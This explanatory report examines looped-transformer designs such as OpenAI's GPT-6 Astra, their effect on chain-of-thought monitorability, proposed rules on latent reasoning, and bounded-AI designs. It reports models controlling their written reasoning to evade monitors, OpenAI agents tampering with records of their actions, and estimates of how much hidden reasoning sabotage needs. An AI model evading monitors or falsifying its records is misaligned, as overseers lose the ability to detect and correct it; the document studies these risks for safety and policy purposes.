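Pachocki's figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out. We also can't work out from it how much deeper Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. An ordinary transformer with more layers would fit Pachocki's statement just as well as a looped one.

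### How recurrent depth works

Geiping and colleagues described their design in February 2025 in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. As Raschka explains, the model has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts: an opening block of two layers, a repeated block of four and a closing block of two. For each token, it computes

e = O(x); sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r; p = C(s_r)

Here x is the input, O the opening block, R the repeated block, C the closing block and r the number of loops. The opening block turns the input into a list of numbers, e. Each loop combines e with the result of the previous loop, sᵢ₋₁, so the original input is available in every loop. After the last loop, the closing block produces p, the probabilities for the next token.

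The input passes through 4 + 4r layers, where r is the number of loops. That is 8 layers with one loop, 36 with eight, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64, all using the same stored weights. The researchers picked the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. The model can also stop early, once another loop hardly changes the probabilities.

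Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a short passage, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) kept improving with more loops. The model can still write out a chain of thought, because the loops only add computation before each token.

Looping was an old idea by 2026. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* traces it to 2016, when Alex Graves at DeepMind let recurrent networks vary how much computation they used at each step. In 2018 *Universal Transformers*, by Dehghani and colleagues, applied this to the transformer. Their network runs one layer repeatedly, and after each run a small trained function determines whether each position needs another run.

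The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose technical report appeared on 27 July 2026, is a recent example that anyone can inspect. It runs a stack of 22 layers twice. It stores half as many layer weights as a model with 44 separate layers, but Raschka notes that it does about the same amount of computation. It also keeps separate attention keys and values for each pass. The developers tried sharing these between passes, which halved the storage for them but made the model worse. Adding a third pass brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable.

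These costs contradict part of Kahn's account. Kahn describes looping as a way to avoid sending tokens through every layer and cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but Nanbeige sends every token through every layer twice. Some designs save computation by letting easy tokens leave the loop early, but nobody has reported that Astra works this way. Kahn also writes that a looped model produces natural language only in its final answer, which isn't true of Geiping's model or Astra.

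### Did looping bring a jump in capability?

*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, gives the best public estimate of how much looping helps. It compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and storage for keys and values. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. They used shorter vectors to compensate for the extra runs, and more experts to restore the number of parameters. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8% to 18%, according to the fitted curves.

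A reduction of 6.8% is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/(1 − 0.068) = 1.07, and a reduction of 18% is a gain of 1.22. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, these gains equal about three weeks and two months of progress. The central estimate of the gain from the transformer was 7.2. Looping would therefore have to work far better in Astra than in these experiments to cause a sudden jump.

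A looped model might work somewhat better than its loss suggests, because loops seem to help more with reasoning than with knowledge. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), another paper in Raschka's summary, tested the two separately. Reusing layers barely changed how much information a model could memorise, but improved its answers to multi-step maths problems. A test that mostly measures reasoning could therefore show a larger benefit than the average loss over ordinary text does.

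Astra's overall score doesn't look like a jump. Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while a model released two days earlier scored 165. Epoch's data from the same month show a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

The increase on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger, with Astra scoring 62.7%, about twice Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But that test squares a model's efficiency relative to a human player. If each model had finished every level and been equally efficient across levels, Opus 5 would have needed 1.8 times as many actions as the human and Astra 1.26 times as many. In that simplified case, Astra would have about doubled the score by using 31% fewer actions than Opus 5.

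Neither score isolates the architecture's effect, because OpenAI also changed many other things. Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training data and training methods. He points to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs on which models practise using software. That practice would explain why Astra improved so much at controlling a computer. In a shorter note, Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". His judgement is consistent with *SMELT*, but he has no inside information about Astra's training.

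An ordinary overall score also doesn't show that looping did nothing. Looping may have supplied part of the improvement that kept OpenAI on the trend, and other companies may use similar designs without saying so. OpenAI could settle much of this by training a smaller version of Astra with and without loops on the same data and budget. Changing the number of loops in the finished model would be cheaper but less informative, because a model trained with three loops may do badly with one simply because it wasn't trained that way.

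### What happened to Astra's written reasoning

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary text, and suggested that the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

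The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring if the flags came from checking the models' actions. But to the extent that they came from reading the models' reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because it wrote less of it down.

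*Safety overview* doesn't discuss architecture, so it doesn't show whether looping caused the decline. But there is other evidence that Astra can do more without writing anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of such tasks (an invented figure), its odds would be 1 to 4 and Astra's would be 8.6 to 4, a success rate of 68%.

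The two models have similar overall scores, so general capability alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Looping is an obvious candidate because it adds steps of computation before each token. Training could also be responsible, if OpenAI gave Astra more practice at answering directly. Comparing models from different companies can't separate these causes.

Experiments on small models show how much training matters. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which Raschka also describes, tested a different kind of recurrence that feeds internal values from one token into the next. With this recurrence, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, but after the researchers trained it to follow instructions, its reasoning was no longer shorter.

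### Is a loop any worse than an extra layer?

Raschka argues that looping adds hidden computation much as making a model larger does. Larger models also write less, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Astra likewise uses fewer tokens than Sol at equal accuracy. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that safety researchers didn't protest when companies added layers for years, and that a competitor could build a very deep ordinary transformer without anyone outside noticing.

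This argument is largely right for a single model with a fixed number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* even suggests that a looped model would probably be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute.

A researcher who had worked on Geiping's model offers some evidence for this in a comment on the *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* post, reporting that the model's internal state can be decoded into something meaningful after each loop. If so, a company could log the decoded states and give them to its monitors. We don't know whether the method would work on Astra, or on a model that had learned to make its internal state look harmless.

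Raschka's argument applies less to future models. Greenblatt worried that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. A company that wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to run the extra layers throughout training, and it can't easily add more later. Geiping's model very rarely used 64 loops during training but could still use them afterwards. A company could therefore train a model cheaply at low depth, test its monitorability and later run it at a much greater depth.

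Greenblatt also asked whether the design would make large increases in depth natural in future training runs, and whether Astra's hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend. He said he would be much less concerned if extra loops brought little benefit. Nanbeige's experience suggests that extra loops often bring little benefit, at least in a small model trained with a fixed number of loops. Geiping's results suggest that the benefit lasts longer on mathematics and programming. Nobody outside the companies knows what happens in models as large as Astra.

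Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, feared that Astra would start a race towards deeper looping. Several experts Kahn consulted were also more worried about this precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, but that was before Pachocki gave the figure for depth.

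### How reassuring is a factor of two?

A twofold increase in depth sounds small, and compared with the thousands of hidden passes that critics of neuralese fear, it is. But hidden reasoning may improve faster than depth. The forum post cites experiments on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete without a chain of thought. In these experiments, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of that time. Twice as many layers would then allow tasks about six times as long:

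2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) = 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2

The post's author, who was involved in the experiments, warns that several other differences between the models may have influenced the result, since models with more layers usually also have more parameters and better training. The author also expects repeating a layer to help less than adding a new one, which has its own weights. A sixfold increase is therefore probably too high an estimate for looping alone.

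A second estimate in the post is more reassuring. By Joey Yudelson's rough calculation, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in a test called SHADE-Arena. If that is right, doubling a model's depth would help it much less with deliberate evasion than with ordinary tasks. But this estimate is based on the same uncertain experiments.

The researcher Geoffrey Irving objected to using a limit on depth as reassurance at all. He had asked experts in circuit complexity, who so far agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. Existing models may already exceed such a limit. If so, Pachocki's figure would show that OpenAI had kept to its previous practice, but not that the practice was safe.

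During the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their actions. The post's author took this as a reason to think that subverting oversight requires less hidden reasoning than previously assumed, because a model that can falsify its records doesn't need to plan everything in one pass. The author still thinks twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust strategy of this kind, but that ten or twenty times its depth might be enough.

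### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to be open about monitorability. OpenAI did publish the unfavourable measurements on the day of the release, but anyone who wanted to know why the scores had fallen had only Pachocki's figure for depth and his remark that monitorability was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

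Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 paper. In September both had made statements similar to Pachocki's about Astra's depth. Afterward, the three dismissed researchers wrote in an open letter that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Korbak said he believed OpenAI had fired him for raising such concerns. OpenAI denied this and accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. They disputed its account and, Understanding AI reports, denied having been The Information's source. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, and the dispute over the dismissals adds nothing to what we know about Astra's design.

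The most informative disclosure came on 10 November, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak. The study measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one, both imperfect proxies for monitorability. It found that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before further training). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what the chain of thought contains.

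Perplexity is another way to express the loss from pretraining. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 2. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction, which developers try to achieve with each new generation of models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning.

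These findings partly support both sides. Raschka was right that better models need less written reasoning even without loops, and Pachocki was right that the decline has causes other than architecture. But if some architectural changes also improve hidden reasoning, the critics were right to ask about them. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Giving up loops might slow this but probably wouldn't stop it.

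Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and that, in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were still no better at evading monitors. It also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation, so a company serving millions of requests would have to pay more for easier monitoring.

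In November, Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. On 5 December, draganover still described GPT-6 Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Without the number of loops and a comparison with an unlooped version, outsiders can't estimate how much monitorability OpenAI would regain by giving up the design.

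## Should latent reasoning be banned, capped or only disclosed?

No known law or binding agreement limited how much hidden reasoning OpenAI could build into GPT-6 Astra. A government or a group of companies could ban designs that feed internal values back into the network in place of text. It could instead cap opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable step. It could also let companies choose their designs but require that monitors catch a set share of a model's misbehaviour. Or it could require companies only to disclose how their models reason and how well overseers can follow that reasoning.

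### One looped model under four rules

Suppose a company builds a 60-layer model that runs ten of its layers four times for each token and still writes out a chain of thought. Each token then passes through 50 + 10 × 4 = 90 layers. At 86 elementary steps per layer, as in the earlier example, looping raises the model's depth from 5,160 steps to 7,740.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who would check it | How it could fail | The looped model |
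|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on feeding values back in place of text | Designs that skip the written token | Inspectors who know the architecture | The wording is too narrow or too broad | Legal under a narrow wording, illegal under a broad one |
| Cap on opaque serial depth | Any design above the limit | An outside evaluator who verifies the depth | Hidden reasoning improves below the cap | Legal with up to 14 loops if the cap is 17,000 |
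| Minimum level of monitorability | Using a model that evades its monitors too often | Testers who try to make it evade them | Tests miss unfamiliar behaviour, or the company disputes the results | Depends on the tests |
| Mandatory disclosure | Secrecy about the design and test results | Auditors | The company reports a decline and releases the model anyway | Legal once the company has reported |

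Of the three options, a ban depends most on its wording. The looped model sends internal values back to an earlier layer, but it still writes a token after every pass. A ban only on replacing tokens would allow this model, even with a thousand loops. A ban on all loops would forbid it, but the company could then store four copies of the ten layers and run them one after another. The result would be an ordinary 90-layer transformer with exactly the same outputs, so overseers would gain nothing. The drafters would also have to exempt attention, which passes internal values forward too, and probably the recurrent memory in hybrids such as Kimi K3.

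A cap on depth treats the looped model and its 90-layer copy alike. Suppose the cap were 17,000 steps, which no open model that reasons in text exceeds. The company could then use up to 14 loops, for a total of 190 layers and 16,340 steps. The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines neuralese using a much looser limit, which it does not propose as a law. It counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, about five per layer, and allows 10,000 of them without text. The looped model performs 450 and would reach that limit only at 195 loops. Any cap would have to apply to the most loops the company ever uses, because the company may be able to add loops after training.

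Now suppose the minimum for monitorability is a 95% detection rate, and monitors catch 288 of the model's 300 sabotage attempts in a test, or 96%. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the test can't show whether the model meets the minimum. The company would also need new tests whenever it changed the number of loops. If the model failed, the company might be able to fix the problem without changing the design. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies can make the model easier to monitor.

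Under mandatory disclosure, the company would report the four loops and the test results, and could then use the model. If the rule allowed a general statement, the company could write that its model's depth is "within a factor of two" of some older model's, as OpenAI's chief scientist did for Astra, and outsiders would learn little.

### Rules on architecture or rules on results

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion he started on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that companies use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The test would measure whether the model could deceive its monitor, even if it wouldn't choose to. Testers would first try hard to bring out this ability, for example by training the model on the sabotage tasks. The monitor would be about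 as capable as the model and could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice.

Hubinger thinks latent reasoning is dangerous almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage. He argued that people who expect interpretability methods to make it safe should be able to show this in such tests. If they can, he sees no need to forbid the design. A company whose model failed the tests could improve its monitor or go back to a more readable design. He suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency measure rather than a full ban.

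One participant, who still preferred Hubinger's rule to no commitment, argued for a promise not to train neuralese models at all. Under Hubinger's rule, the test comes only after the company has paid for the training. Employees who want to release the model would then argue about how hard the testers should have tried, a question Hubinger himself called probably the trickiest. Going back to the old design would mean another very expensive training run, so the participant expected half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour testers already know to look for, while a readable chain of thought can reveal others.

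Hubinger replied that people inside a company will find it easier to stop a design once they have clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The other participant agreed that evidence helps but doubted that it would come in time. Latent reasoning might change only how fast hidden abilities grow with each generation. Suppose the longest task a model can do without writing anything doubles with each generation of ordinary transformers, and a new design raises the factor to 2.5 (both numbers are invented). After one generation, the new design can do tasks 25% longer, a gap that could easily come from better training. After four, it can do tasks 2.4 times as long, but by then the company may have built its software, data and hardware around the design.

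Others in the discussion disagreed about which rule would be easier to enforce. One thought terms like "neuralese" are too vague for binding rules and welcomed Hubinger's test because it would also limit ordinary transformers, which can do more without written reasoning as they grow. Another pointed out that unbounded serial depth has a precise mathematical definition, so a rule against it is feasible. This person gave such designs only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but thought the problem could quickly become much more dangerous.

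A third participant asked how anyone could still rely on monitors after the security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face but wasn't running at the time. A high score on a monitorability test is no protection if the company doesn't run the monitor, so a rule on monitorability would also have to require companies to run one.

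The advocate of an architecture rule suggested combining the rule with Hubinger's test, or replacing the test's pass mark with a duty to publish results. Publication allows a wider range of tests, because outsiders can still learn something from results too uncertain to block a model.

### Reports that outsiders can check

Redwood Research set out a detailed disclosure proposal in September 2026. It covers any general-purpose model inside a company if the model is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that nobody plans to release. A company loses much less by abandoning a prototype than by abandoning a finished flagship. Testing prototypes could also provide some of the early evidence that Hubinger's critic feared would come too late.

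The companies would regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across these models, and an outside evaluator would verify it. Interviews with employees might be enough, without access to the designs, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. To reveal less about its architecture, a company could express each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. Interviews would probably expose a design a thousand times as deep as today's, since many engineers would know about it, but they seem less reliable for distinguishing a design 1.5 times as deep from one twice as deep.

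Companies would also share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, without trade secrets. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new design makes a model much deeper.

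Finally, each company would publish a policy that explains which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that a deeper one is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would announce any policy change and say roughly how much of its research goes into risky designs. A company could follow all of this and still give monitorability very little weight, but outsiders would know that it did.

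A think-tank report looks at what companies already disclose. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend five indicators:

- outside access to the chain of thought and to details of the architecture;
- how easily people can read the reasoning;
- how well the reasoning matches what the model computed;
- how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
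- how much the chain of thought helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions.

A comparison of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 found that no company covered all five indicators, though each indicator was reported by at least one. Most of the figures came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

Access to the chain of thought is the most sensitive item. Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would give access only to qualified third parties. The Frontier Model Forum also doesn't recommend making internal reasoning public, because developers might then train their models to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less useful to overseers.

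### What a restriction might cost

Opponents of a restriction can point out that text discards information, so a model that passed on whole vectors might need fewer steps. *13 Arguments* adds that such a model could in principle do everything a transformer with a chain of thought can, and use hidden steps where they are more efficient. Hidden recurrence mainly slows pretraining, which matters less as companies spend a larger share of their computation on later training.

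Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a co-author of that paper describes an informal poll of technical AI safety researchers. The researchers' median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human level, but their answers varied enormously. The co-author suspected that companies would give up readable reasoning if the gain were more than about threefold.

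If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a company that gives up a threefold gain falls one year behind in algorithms, and one that gives up a tenfold gain falls about two years behind. If we count all sources of progress, which together yield a thirtyfold gain each year, the delays are about four months and eight months. A leading company might accept a four-month delay if its competitors did too.

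Nobody has shown gains of this size in a large model. Davies and Bearman write that no leading model is confirmed to reason fully in internal values, and *What is neuralese?* likewise describes the benefits as theoretical. Companies might also have practical reasons to avoid such a design. Models can learn how people reason in words from existing text, but there is no comparable collection of internal vectors to learn from. Deeper models also take longer over each training step. If a run can last only six months and each step takes ten times as long, the model gets a tenth as many steps. Processing more data in each step makes up for this only to a point. Customers and developers also use written reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction.

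These points make large gains less likely in the near future but don't rule them out. A restriction would be hardest to maintain when it is most needed, because companies' incentive to break it grows with the efficiency gain. They would have little reason to break it for a slight improvement, but if latent reasoning turned out to be ten times as efficient, a voluntary agreement would probably collapse.

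A second objection is that no clear legal boundary separates looping from ordinary depth, as the 90-layer copy shows. This is a good argument against banning loops but a weaker one against capping them, since laws often limit things that vary by degree, such as speed.

Competition is probably the most serious obstacle. An opinion article in Mint accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of having "fired the starting gun" on a more dangerous race with Astra. If one company keeps its models' reasoning readable and they perform worse as a result, customers may switch to a company that doesn't. According to Kahn, hidden reasoning also appeals to companies commercially because rivals can't copy it as easily by training their own models on the outputs.

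Delaney and colleagues see this as a coordination problem, in which everyone might be better off with readable models but no company wants to accept the disadvantage alone. Verified disclosure could help by showing each company whether the others were keeping their models readable. But OpenAI released Astra despite the criticism, and Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to keep models monitorable.

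An agreement would probably be easier to reach before companies depend on latent reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. *What is neuralese?* warns that companies could otherwise move away from readable reasoning in small steps that each seem reasonable and technically keep to past commitments. But if an early rule held for some years and then collapsed, overseers might suddenly face latent reasoning with little experience of it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want outside researchers to work on ways to monitor new architectures even while others try to preserve the present ones.

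The case for restricting long hidden chains is much stronger than the case for restricting a few loops. A cap set several times above today's depths would barely constrain companies now, since no leading model is known to come near it, and it would stop a sudden move to full latent reasoning until researchers could show that they can monitor it. For a model like the one with ten looped layers, verified disclosure and regular tests seem more reasonable than a ban, because the benefit and the harm are both probably modest and nobody has measured either well.

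### Laws and commitments by December 2026

We know of no law, binding agreement or unconditional company commitment that restricted latent reasoning as of December 2026. General AI laws in the European Union, China or US states might affect it indirectly.

The Frontier Model Forum's conditional preference for architectures that need written reasoning is the closest thing to an industry norm, and nobody enforces it. Companies' disclosures are also voluntary. In September Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, but outsiders were still waiting for the details in December.

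The main US proposals would regulate what AI systems can do or how companies test them, not how they reason. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) describes a bill of 23 July that would require transparency and outside audits from leading developers and let the Department of Commerce suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. Lawmakers could add opaque serial depth and monitorability tests to such a bill without banning any design.

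A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill defines superintelligence by a system's abilities, so the ban could cover an ordinary transformer but not a weak latent reasoner. The bill would also create a federal department to set safety requirements and inspect powerful models before release, which could presumably include rules on monitorability. The bill was still in committee in the autumn.

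Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. None is specifically about architecture, but two could support a rule on latent reasoning. Embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic has already begun working, could verify a model's depth if they had the access of an employee. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the government could block models that fail independent tests.

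Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had "largely stalled" by then. Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the White House may resist any bill they pass.

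## Can AI be useful yet built so that it cannot outsmart people?

Rules on latent reasoning would limit how much of a model's reasoning can be hidden from its overseers. Other proposals would limit what the model can do, so that people could stay in control even without understanding its reasoning. These proposals would remove something a system needs to outsmart people, such as broad knowledge or the power to act, but are meant to leave it capable enough for useful work.

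### Human limits on memory and speed

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes giving a machine the limits of a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle about as wide a range of mental work as a person. The proposed AGI would be no more capable than an average person but still general enough for many kinds of work.

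People can hold only about seven items in mind, so the machine's working memory would contain two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory. It would also have to take longer over harder choices, as people do. Human decision time rises linearly with the entropy of the options, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely options have an entropy of 3 bits and 64 have 6, so choosing among 64 would add twice as much delay.

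Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also build human biases into the machine. They expect the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate what a plan will take, to stop it from planning a successful takeover. But the same bias would spoil its plan for a clinical trial, and a failed takeover could still do a lot of damage.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit shows how hard it is to choose such numbers. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then store roughly all the text of English Wikipedia. The limit would exclude GPT-3 but allow a newer model with 5 billion parameters. They would prefer a much lower limit, and cite Alan Turing's 1950 figure of 10 million bits. That is enough for about 600,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest LSTM had in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a machine this constrained might not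 be general at all. They also warn that capping operations per second isn't enough, because the machine might use each operation better than the brain does.

### Specialists that know only one subject

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes removing most of the machine's knowledge without reducing its speed. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that does a given job.

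The plan assumes that AI systems can already rewrite and improve other AI systems. Engineers would ask such a system for the shortest program that can still learn whatever subjects they test it on. Vocabulary and facts take up space and aren't needed for learning, so the program should lack them. It should also lack plans for the outside world, because those plans would have to include facts about the world. Babies show that the ability to learn can be separated from knowledge, since they are born knowing no words but can learn any language.

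Teachers then give each copy of the learner a narrow curriculum. One copy might study aerodynamics but learn nothing about politics or human language. Engineers can compress the trained specialist again to remove its ability to learn, and can restore it to the same saved state before every task so that it keeps nothing from earlier ones. The specialist could still be far better than any person at work within its subject, such as designing hypersonic aircraft.

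Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, rules out open-ended goals. According to Mateusz's summary in *Bounded AI might be viable*, an AI service delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Translating a contract by noon would qualify, but raising a company's profits for as long as possible would not. The report's subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, indicates that a large collection of services would still do the work people expect from a general agent.

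A specialist may infer knowledge that was left out of its training. Drexler says it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a specialist could infer when its training material includes informal knowledge of the world. The compact learner could also be dangerous, because it has a general ability to learn and is small enough to copy easily. A thief could teach it anything. It would be much like the simple core of intelligence that Byrnes fears someone will discover.

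### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to build AI without agency, the pursuit of goals through action. The "Scientist AI" they propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) could know a great deal about the world but would leave all action to people.

Even answering a question can affect events, though. If a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money, causing the failure. A system rewarded for correct predictions could learn to make such predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the prediction. They claim only that these measures reduce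 the risk of agency emerging.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help with research, including on how to build even smarter AI more safely. They think using agents for that work is particularly dangerous. But the Scientist AI's answers could also help a less careful developer build an agent.

### A bar on three properties together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes a rule that would allow all of these designs. It would bar systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at mental work). A system that lacks one of the three would be permitted, with supervision matched to its risk.

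| Missing property | What Aguirre would still allow | Proposal that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Artificial stupidity |
| High generality | A self-driving car | Drexler's specialists |
| High autonomy | A capable, general system that can hardly act by itself | Scientist AI |

Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he argues that these tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. For example, biologists and chemists could use them to speed up medicine without a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He accepts that curing all diseases would take longer this way and considers the delay a real drawback.

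### Designing an antibiotic in two ways

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that blocks a protein a bacterium needs, without harming human cells. Drexler describes linked specialist AI systems for engineering, which we can adapt to this task. One specialist talks with the chemist and turns the request into a formal description of the protein, the required binding strength and the human proteins to avoid. A second proposes molecules, and a third scores them in simulations. A fourth stores good new designs in a catalogue, so the whole system improves at chemistry even if every specialist starts each job from the same saved state. The chemist receives a ranked list and tests the best candidates.

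A chemist using a Scientist AI gives it earlier results and asks how likely each molecule is to work. If the answers are 30% for molecule A and 5% for molecule B (invented figures), the chemist tests A, adds the result to the data and asks again.

| | Drexler's specialists | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | Chemistry, plus enough language in one part to discuss it | Potentially all of science, including psychology and computing |
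| What the chemist gets | Ranked designs | Answers with probabilities |
| How someone could undo the limit | Add the missing knowledge | Connect the answers to software that acts |

Mateusz considers a more autonomous version of the specialist, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cells or lab-grown tissue. It must understand the literature and design experiments without having a good model of human psychology or the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. A trusted person or an ordinary program checks each experiment before the assistant runs it. Since the assistant also searches the internet, it would be hard to keep the forbidden knowledge from it.

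Mateusz also describes a stranger idea, without necessarily taking it seriously. Developers would train the drug designer only on scientific texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model would translate its medical findings into English and refuse to translate anything else. If the designer escaped, it would have trouble manipulating people, and unexpected Sumerian on the internet would give it away.

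None of these limits prevents misuse. The system has to recognise molecules that poison human cells in order to reject them, so a user who reversed the scoring could use it to search for poisons. Mateusz calls a field high-risk when beneficial abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones, and gives medical research as an example.

### Putting limited parts together

Drexler warns that people could combine safe specialist AIs into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. Designing a circuit and planning a political strategy both mean choosing steps towards a goal, and he sees no sharp boundary between them.

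A Scientist AI would be easier to convert into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI would still only answer questions. Developers have built coding agents in much the same way, by connecting language models, which predict text, to tools.

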